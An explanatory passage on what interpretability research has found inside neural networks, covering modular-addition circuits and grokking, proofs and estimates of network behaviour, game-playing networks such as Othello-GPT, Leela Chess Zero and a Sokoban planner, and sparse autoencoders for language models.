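One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but adding the second widens that answer's lead over the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 positions, the right answer scores 1 at any single frequency and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network mainly uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

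### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues looked for this procedure in the network's weights. Any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves at up to 56 frequencies, plus a constant. In the weights that represent the inputs, only six frequencies had a significant size, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights leading from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at those five frequencies. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a candidate answer.

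The researchers then removed individual frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the others did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers also found 433 neurons whose activations closely followed a short formula at a single frequency. Replacing all 433 activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

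This is unusually strong evidence because the explanation predicts which parts of the network matter, and the network performs slightly better when researchers delete what the explanation leaves out. But 79 neurons fit the formula less well, and 5% of the variation in the scores remains unexplained.

### The sudden improvement on unseen sums

The network soon got all its training sums right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

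Knowing the procedure allowed Nanda and colleagues to see what was happening before the jump. They went back to saved copies of the network and measured the loss in two new ways, once with only the five important frequencies left in the scores and once with only those five removed. They identified three phases:

- For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
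- Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to rely on the circular procedure more and more, though its accuracy on unseen sums barely changed.
- Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen sums jumped.

Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The circular procedure needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something with a similar effect, the networks didn't grok this task.

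Most of the procedure was already in place before the test scores jumped at around 10,000 passes, though someone who had only the scores would have thought the network suddenly discovered how to add. But the researchers had to analyse the finished network to learn which five frequencies to measure, and they say they can't predict when a jump will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers typically find such measures by analysing the completed mechanism and then looking back. It also describes a later account of grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which correctly predicted two new effects. In one, "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising.

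### A second procedure for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A transformer with ordinary attention used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. A transformer whose attention did not vary with the input used a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza procedure also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the line. The score for candidate c is

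|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2, but at frequency 1 that answer scores 0.90 for the first sum and only 0.22 for the second. The Clock gives 1 in both cases. The Pizza fails completely when two numbers are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network could not distinguish the two sums. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, and adding more frequencies helps with pairs that are nearly opposite.

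To tell the procedures apart, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time from the second network's input representation and deleted the rest. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network relied heavily on combining circles, since its accuracy was 33% with one and 91% with three.

The difference in attention plausibly explains the difference in procedure. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can perform. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Network B, for example, finds |x1 − x2| by adding the outputs of two such neurons. When the researchers varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, they found sharp switches between the procedures. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used neither procedure.

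Both explanations have since changed. Zhong and colleagues had tested every input to confirm what the Pizza's feed-forward layer produces, but they had not explained how the neurons produce it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses that gap. Its subtitle describes the layer as computing "numerical integration", which means approximating an area by adding up many small pieces.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. It compares this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. This narrows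 the answer to roughly every fourth number, and groups with other spacings narrow it further.

These accounts are compatible, just as counting and logic gates could both describe Network A at different levels of detail. The more abstract description covers more networks, but it leaves out which sums have the smallest margin for error, which anyone worried about mistakes would want to know.

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of things with a suitable rule for combining any two of them. The ways of shuffling five cards form another. Researchers have also tried to explain networks that learn other groups, and "Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks" reports structure that earlier work on these networks had not identified. A published mechanism may therefore be incomplete even for a task that mathematicians understand completely, and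 another network may use a different one.

### Proving how accurate a network is

An explanation can also provide a performance guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no feed-forward layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

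In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to into the output scores. For the input 10, 7, 12, 11, the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 gets 21%, the 10 gets 6% and the 7 almost none, so 12 receives the highest score.

The most direct way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but its length grows rapidly with the number of inputs. The researchers therefore looked for shorter proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy.

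The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and any one other number, it must also be right when several other numbers appear together. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter "sub-cubic" proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They treat all clearly smaller numbers as a group and assume that the most harmful one is present.

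| Proof | Estimated arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one of its refinements | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder limit on approximation errors | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks in the last row are as accurate as those in the first, and only the proofs are weaker. The refinement missing from the fourth row makes the proof less likely to combine two worst cases that can't happen together. These guarantees don't have the 5% chance of being wrong that a statistical bound from testing has, but they hold only for inputs drawn evenly from the full set.

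Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to use more knowledge of the mechanism. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the network matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes using such proofs to judge explanations, because a tight guarantee requires an accurate explanation and a short proof requires a simple one. An explanation can fail this test even if it is right about the main mechanism, because omitting the small leftover parts can make the guarantee useless.

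Those leftovers were the main obstacle. In a proof, researchers have to assume that the errors they can't explain all go in the worst direction. If each of 50 steps could enlarge an error by 10%, the worst-case error would be about 117 times the original, even if the errors in the real network mostly cancelled. The researchers met this problem in a network with one layer, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

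### Estimating behaviour without running the network

One way around this is to give up certainty and estimate what the leftover parts will typically do. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to build such estimates for whole networks. *Competing with sampling*, about the center's work in 2025, illustrates why this could be useful with a disaster that requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the chance of disaster by testing the system as a whole would take about 10^18 trials. A tester who knows that the events are independent could instead estimate each chance separately and multiply them, using about 3 million trials.

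The group calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the network's structure. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs. A tester would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would be adjusted only for those 100 inputs until the network's structure gave a reason to expect similar outputs on the others.

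The explanation behind such an estimate only has to be usable by an algorithm, so it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. This goal differs from Nanda's, and achieving it would still leave the network opaque to people. The group conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets an algorithm match the accuracy of random sampling in the same computing time. In 2025 it reported solutions for several problems built from random numbers, and partial progress on a network with a single trained layer.

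Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) published the first detailed result for whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of neurons in layers. If a single neuron's total before the ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives its average activation as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 runs instead would typically give an error of about 0.006. The paper's algorithm extends this calculation to a whole network by carrying averages, variances and correlations from layer to layer, along with corrections for how far the activations depart from a bell curve. More corrections give a better estimate but take longer.

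The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic, across a very wide range of compute budgets. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic for the same accuracy. With about as much arithmetic as it takes to sample N inputs, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N. Sampling would usually miss such events. According to the paper, however, the programs often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had seriously optimised them for real hardware.

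The larger limitation is that these networks are untrained and have random weights. Training can create particular patterns among many neurons that the algorithm ignores. The algorithm also performs worse on deeper networks. The researchers hope to build up "advice" during training that specifies which patterns the algorithm should track, and they expect this step to be much harder. In *predicting a network without running*, the blogger jamesrahenry describes a contest the group is running, with prizes of over $150,000, for estimating a network's average outputs from its weights with limited computation.

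### Why 226,000 weights can be easier than 432

The Alignment Research Center has also studied small trained networks, which it released in January 2026. Its *AlgZoo* discusses three networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | They calculated an error rate of 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate |
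| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | They think they more or less understand it, and their estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | They explained some of its neurons but could not match sampling |

Parts of the largest network are easy to follow. Two of its 16 hidden neurons, which we can call p and q, update approximately like this when the network reads a new number x:

new p = ReLU(p + q)
new q = ReLU(x − p − q)

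If p and q start at zero and the inputs are 3, 5 and 4, the pair (p, q) becomes (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). p holds the largest number before the latest one, and q holds the amount, if any, by which the latest exceeds it. The researchers explained five neurons in this way. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. The researchers also used the same idea to design a network by hand. It was 99% accurate, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design.

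The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights, so size can't be the only reason the smaller network is harder to explain. One difference is that Nanda's team didn't have to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights more efficiently than by sampling. Modular addition also repeats in a regular way, and the team used long-established mathematical tools for analysing such patterns to reduce thousands of weights to five frequencies. The task also has only 12,769 inputs, so the researchers could check every one.

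Nanda and colleagues say that even with these advantages the analysis took a lot of manual work. They expect larger models to be harder to analyze because those models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks. Their measures of progress also apply only to small networks on this one task. The Alignment Research Center argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to explain the 432-weight network, since a language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list.

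## What is known about networks that play games

Someone who writes a game-playing program by hand decides whether it searches ahead, scores positions with a formula or looks up moves in a table. Nobody makes that choice for a network that learns to play, so researchers have to find out afterwards which of these it does. Games are well suited to this research because researchers know the rules exactly and can often use another program to check which move is best.

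### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games. Each game was only a list of the squares played, and the network had to predict the next square. They gave it no board, no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other.

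The games consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned to play legally, not to win. On games it had not seen, its preferred move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a new copy trained without any games that began on a particular one of the four possible opening squares still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

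A hand-written program for this task would keep a board in memory, update it after every move and then test each empty square. Li and colleagues checked whether Othello-GPT also had something like a board by training probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at best, compared with 26% when the network was untrained.

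They then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, and let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board has eight legal moves and seven of the network's top eight predictions are legal, that counts as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 tests, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. Since errors come in pairs, at least 94% of the tests had none. The method also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the network wasn't repeating what had happened in earlier games with the same position.

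### Mine and yours

A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did badly in this study, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated, non-linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler form, in which the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Black and white therefore swap the labels "mine" and "yours" after every move.

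| Method of predicting each square | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of that square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The pattern arises because a disc's color is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe can't compute that, so the probe with a hidden layer was probably converting "mine" and "yours" into colors itself. Using "mine" and "yours" as labels also made it easier to edit the network's representation of the board. Adding the direction for "mine" to the activations changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the direction for "empty"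 erased a disc with an average of 0.02.

High probe accuracy still has to be compared with a baseline, because many discs never change colour and a list of who played where already gives much of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with baselines that record such facts but never flip a disc, and found that the case for an internal board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels. It also found that Othello-GPT's preferred move is legal in 99.94% of all positions but in 98.67% of those after a player has had to pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so we would expect a network that swaps "mine" and "yours" every turn to make more mistakes after one.

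### Many local rules

A hand-written program works out the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT can't use one layer per move, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even from a version with a single layer.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network identifies empty squares. Attention heads in its first layer copy information about which squares players have used. After this step, a probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues treat this as only a hint about how the network determines the colours of the discs on occupied squares.

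Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network works out the board before finding legal moves. If it always did, the complete board should be readable in the same layer as the correct moves or an earlier one. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves were often readable first. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal, so a cruder rule could be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. They therefore suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves.

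*From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of rule violations in Othello-GPT, cites work with a title that states this view more bluntly, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". A heuristic here could be a rule about particular squares, such as "if D3 was just played, D4 was yours and D5 was mine, then D4 is now flipped". Othello has 960 ways to trap discs, if each combination of the square played and the disc at the far end of the line counts as one. A programmer would cover them all with one loop, but a network could learn many of them separately and get a few wrong without affecting the rest.

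Anyone who knows Othello and some programming can write a short program that never makes an illegal move, which is slightly better than Othello-GPT does. But that program wouldn't describe how the network chooses its moves, just as Bouton's theorem doesn't describe how a search program plays Nim. A description of the network's own rules would be much longer, and researchers have so far explained only parts of the network.

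### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million weights and takes one pass to turn a position into a probability for each legal move. On its own, it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. The researchers investigated whether it plays this well by recognizing patterns in the current position or by computing future moves.

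The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move. They discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve, since those might require only an easy pattern, and those that the stronger network got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should make some use of h4 when it chooses the knight move.

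The network treats each square as a token, so the researchers could test this one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into a run on the original. Doing this in one of the middle layers for the square where the follow-up move would land, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the activations for the most important other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. This comparison excluded the landing square of the first move and the square they had changed.

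One attention head seems to carry this information back to the first move. Setting one of its attention values to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the follow-up piece from using its landing square, which should hide what the piece could do from there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe also identified the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

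These results are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move in these positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because the researchers deliberately chose hard puzzles. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles they kept. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, whereas minimax compares several.

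Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that the network compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles where it was roughly evenly split between two first moves. Disturbing the square where the follow-up move in one line lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as we would expect if it compared the two. In longer puzzles, Cruz found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth. The same attention head seemed to work similarly at different distances, but its importance depended heavily on the type of puzzle, including whether checkmate was coming. Cruz can't say whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network that has learned the typical pattern of a knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate might also make special use of the square h4.

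### Finding the right move and not playing it

Even if the network looks ahead, it may not choose the move that looking ahead favors. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a preferred move from every layer by leaving out what the later layers add. They had these partial networks play one another and calculated a rating for each.

| Where they read the move (layers numbered from 0) | Rating |
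|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Whole network | 2,268 |

The last layer greatly improves play, but it also replaces some correct answers with wrong ones. The researchers collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move and the full network didn't. In all of them, the full network preferred the rest of the winning line once the first move had been played. When the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, the follow-up move still mattered in much the same way, but the effects were somewhat smaller and the probe's accuracy was 79% instead of 90%.

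The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safe play too strongly. They calculated a change to the activations that would make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and applied it near the end of the network. The network then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before the change and failed 129 that it had solved.

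This shows that a preference for safety affects the network's choices. It is weaker evidence that the preference alone explains the forgotten puzzles, because with the same change the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to be attacking moves, so any push towards attack might help. The researchers say they can't describe exactly how the network implements this preference.

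In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A program that compared those estimates would usually have found the correct move by looking one move ahead. The full engine, which searches, can solve these puzzles if it has enough time. Someone who knew only that the network contained a look-ahead mechanism would expect it to play the correct move, and would be wrong in every one of these puzzles.

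### One position in detail

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced a newer Leela network's computation in a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. To find out why, they replaced its feed-forward and attention layers with approximations that use a large dictionary of features. Three chess players rated how consistently these features responded to one thing. Features from the feed-forward layers averaged 4.15 out of 5, against 2.05 for the network's own neurons, so the case for interpreting neurons directly looks weaker here than Cammarata's examples suggest.

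One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Copying it onto h7, which no rook defends, cut the probability of the checkmate to 9.3%. Another feature detects White's own pawns. Switching it off on g2, where White has a pawn that has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. The researchers traced part of the influence through features related to exchanging queens and to threats from the enemy rook.

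Lin and colleagues also compared the features that most affected the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, the two moves shared only about 7% of these features, which suggests that the network evaluates competing moves largely in parallel. The researchers could not interpret every feature, and their rules for when some tactical features should be active were right only about 70% of the time.

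A network can also depend on having seen similar positions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a different chess network, which has 270 million weights and also plays without search, is rated 2,750 at ordinary chess but drops closer to amateur level at Chess960. Minimax works the same way from any starting arrangement, so such a large drop suggests that this network relies heavily on familiar kinds of position.

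People have written very strong chess programs, but those programs search through huge numbers of positions. Nobody could use these findings to write a program that, without searching, plays as well as Leela's network does in a single pass. A programmer would know to pass information from a follow-up move back to the first move, but not how to choose the follow-up or how much weight to give it relative to everything else the network uses.

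### Plans for pushing boxes

Researchers have come closer to writing out the procedure a network follows in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Most of this work studies one network, which learned by trial and reward without being given a search procedure or a model of what its moves would do. Earlier researchers had noticed that it solved more puzzles if they gave it extra computing steps before its first move.

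In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the network's plans, watched the plans form and showed that editing them changed the network's behaviour. The planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found the plans directly in the activations and examined the weights that build them.

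The main part of the network has 96 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the grid. Some channels stand for pushing a box in a particular direction. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active on the squares where the box will move down, and a "right" channel is active where it will move right.

A simplified row of seven squares shows how the network extends a plan. The box is on square 2 and the target is square 6.

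1. The network detects the box and activates the "right" channel on square 2. It also detects the target and activates the channel on square 5, because pushing a box right from there would put it on square 6.
2. One set of weights extends the path forwards, from square 2 to square 3. Another extends it backwards, from square 5 to square 4.
3. The two parts meet, and the channel is now active on squares 2 to 5. Negative signals from the target stop the path from continuing past it.

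Other weights let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to go straight when it can. A wall in the way produces negative activations, which the same weights spread back along the path, erasing its last few steps. A different path can then replace it. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

Several experiments support this account. At each step, the researchers reset the 59 channels that carry paths, to stop them from storing a plan between steps, and the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Resetting the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while resetting 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. By editing the channels for the movements of boxes and the player, the researchers could change the network's move in 88% of cases.

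The researchers also used the explanation to improve the network. They made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large, which helped the network hold longer paths. It then solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. The researchers found similar weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and the 10.5% fall shows that channels outside the path system matter too. Still, a programmer could write a planner from their description, with grids for each direction and rules for extending and erasing paths. The planner's score on the same puzzles would show how much of the network's ability the description captures. The hardest part would probably be reproducing the exact signal strengths, which determine which of two conflicting paths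 survives.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero, and new ones

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether it had nevertheless learned concepts that human players use. Programmers of ordinary chess engines have written formulas that express concepts such as king safety as numbers. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict such numbers from the network's activations at different stages of training. Once the network was trained, they could predict many of them accurately.

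Many of the concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly, which suggests that the network acquires a lot of chess knowledge quickly during a period of training. However, a successful prediction doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose its moves. Researchers have some of the terms for AlphaZero but not the formula that combines them, whereas anyone could read the whole scoring formula of Samuel's checkers program.

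In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that human players don't have. They found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games, and used versions of the network saved at different stages of training to select complex positions that illustrated new concepts. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four got better at solving others of the same kind.

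This is a stronger test than asking someone to label a feature, because the players had to use what they had learned. But four players are too few to estimate how much other people would gain. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. Practice alone might also have helped. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero evaluates positions on the assumption that both sides play perfectly, while human players have other aims, so a concept that suits AlphaZero may not always suit them.

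The grandmasters learned from examples, much as the network had. A player can get better at recognising when a certain kind of move works without being able to state the rule a programmer would need. AlphaZero may also have concepts the researchers did not find, and a single plan can combine several concepts.

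## What is known about the inside of large language models

Researchers who study a chess network can check a proposed explanation against the rules of the game and a strong engine. Researchers who study language models have no equivalent check, because there is no agreed list of the concepts a model needs to continue a text. Since 2023, many researchers have tried to extract such a list from the models and then work out how one concept leads to another.

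### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary. Each item is a direction in the space of activations, with length 1. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, d1, d2 and so on are the directions, and z1, z2 and so on measure how strongly each item is present, the autoencoder computes:

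```
z = ReLU(W·x + c)
reconstruction = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + ... + b
```

Training sets W, c, b and the directions by lowering this loss, averaged over a great many activations:

```
loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ·(z1 + z2 + ...)
```

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the z values to zero. The researchers set the penalty's strength by choosing λ.

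The toy network that stored five features at the corners of a pentagon shows what the penalty does. When only feature 1 is present, the two hidden numbers are (1, 0). A dictionary of the five directions can rebuild them exactly as 1 times direction 1, or as 1.62 times direction 2 plus 1.62 times direction 5. The penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, their directions add up to 0.62 times direction 2, and the reconstruction with the smallest penalty uses only feature 2. The toy network makes the same mistake, because its two hidden numbers are the same in both cases.

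The penalty also makes items look weaker than they are. With λ at 0.1, the loss for feature 1 is lowest when z1 is 0.95 instead of 1. Some newer designs therefore limit the number of active items directly. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest items for each input.

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items, and mostly studied one with 4,096. That dictionary had separate items for DNA sequences and legal language. Anthropic later built far larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.

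The 2023 researchers took no position on whether a model is made of such features or the features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a single number they could use to judge whether a dictionary was right, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

### Whether the dictionary items are real

A dictionary never reconstructs a model's activations completely. In 2024 OpenAI trained one with 16 million items on GPT-4's activations. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

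The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the 131,000 features in one run's dictionary also turned up in another run. The other 70% may still be real. If the model had a million features and each run found 131,000 of them at random, two runs would share only about 13%. But the low overlap means no one should treat a single dictionary as the complete list.

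Researchers can check a dictionary against the truth only if they know the true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, invented some. They made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200, then trained four types of autoencoder with dictionaries of 3,200 entries. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is the score for always guessing the average and 100% is perfect reconstruction. TopK found 43% of the true features and the other three found 7–9%. They found the common ones and missed nearly all the rare ones.

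The artificial features pointed in random directions, but a real model's features may be arranged in a way that suits autoencoders better, so the researchers also tested autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random versions. The first kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values. The second did the same with the encoder weights, which largely determine when each item is active. The third let the directions change, but each had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

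| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well written descriptions predict when items are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a property from a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Two random directions in this model's residual stream, which has 2,304 numbers per token, typically overlap by about 0.02, but a direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its random starting point can overlap by 0.6 with a real feature, so it might approximate that feature. The table is good evidence that an autoencoder can pass the standard tests without accurate directions, but much weaker evidence that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

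Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a control like the one in the dead-salmon paper. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each dictionary item, then judged whether the tokens marked in various texts fitted that description. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random weights.

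As with the probe of BERT, individual words may explain the result, because an item that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each item and found that items in later layers were less tied to particular tokens in trained models, but stayed simple in random models. The usual score does not capture this difference, although it did separate trained from random weights better in the smallest models. Earlier work on chess had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

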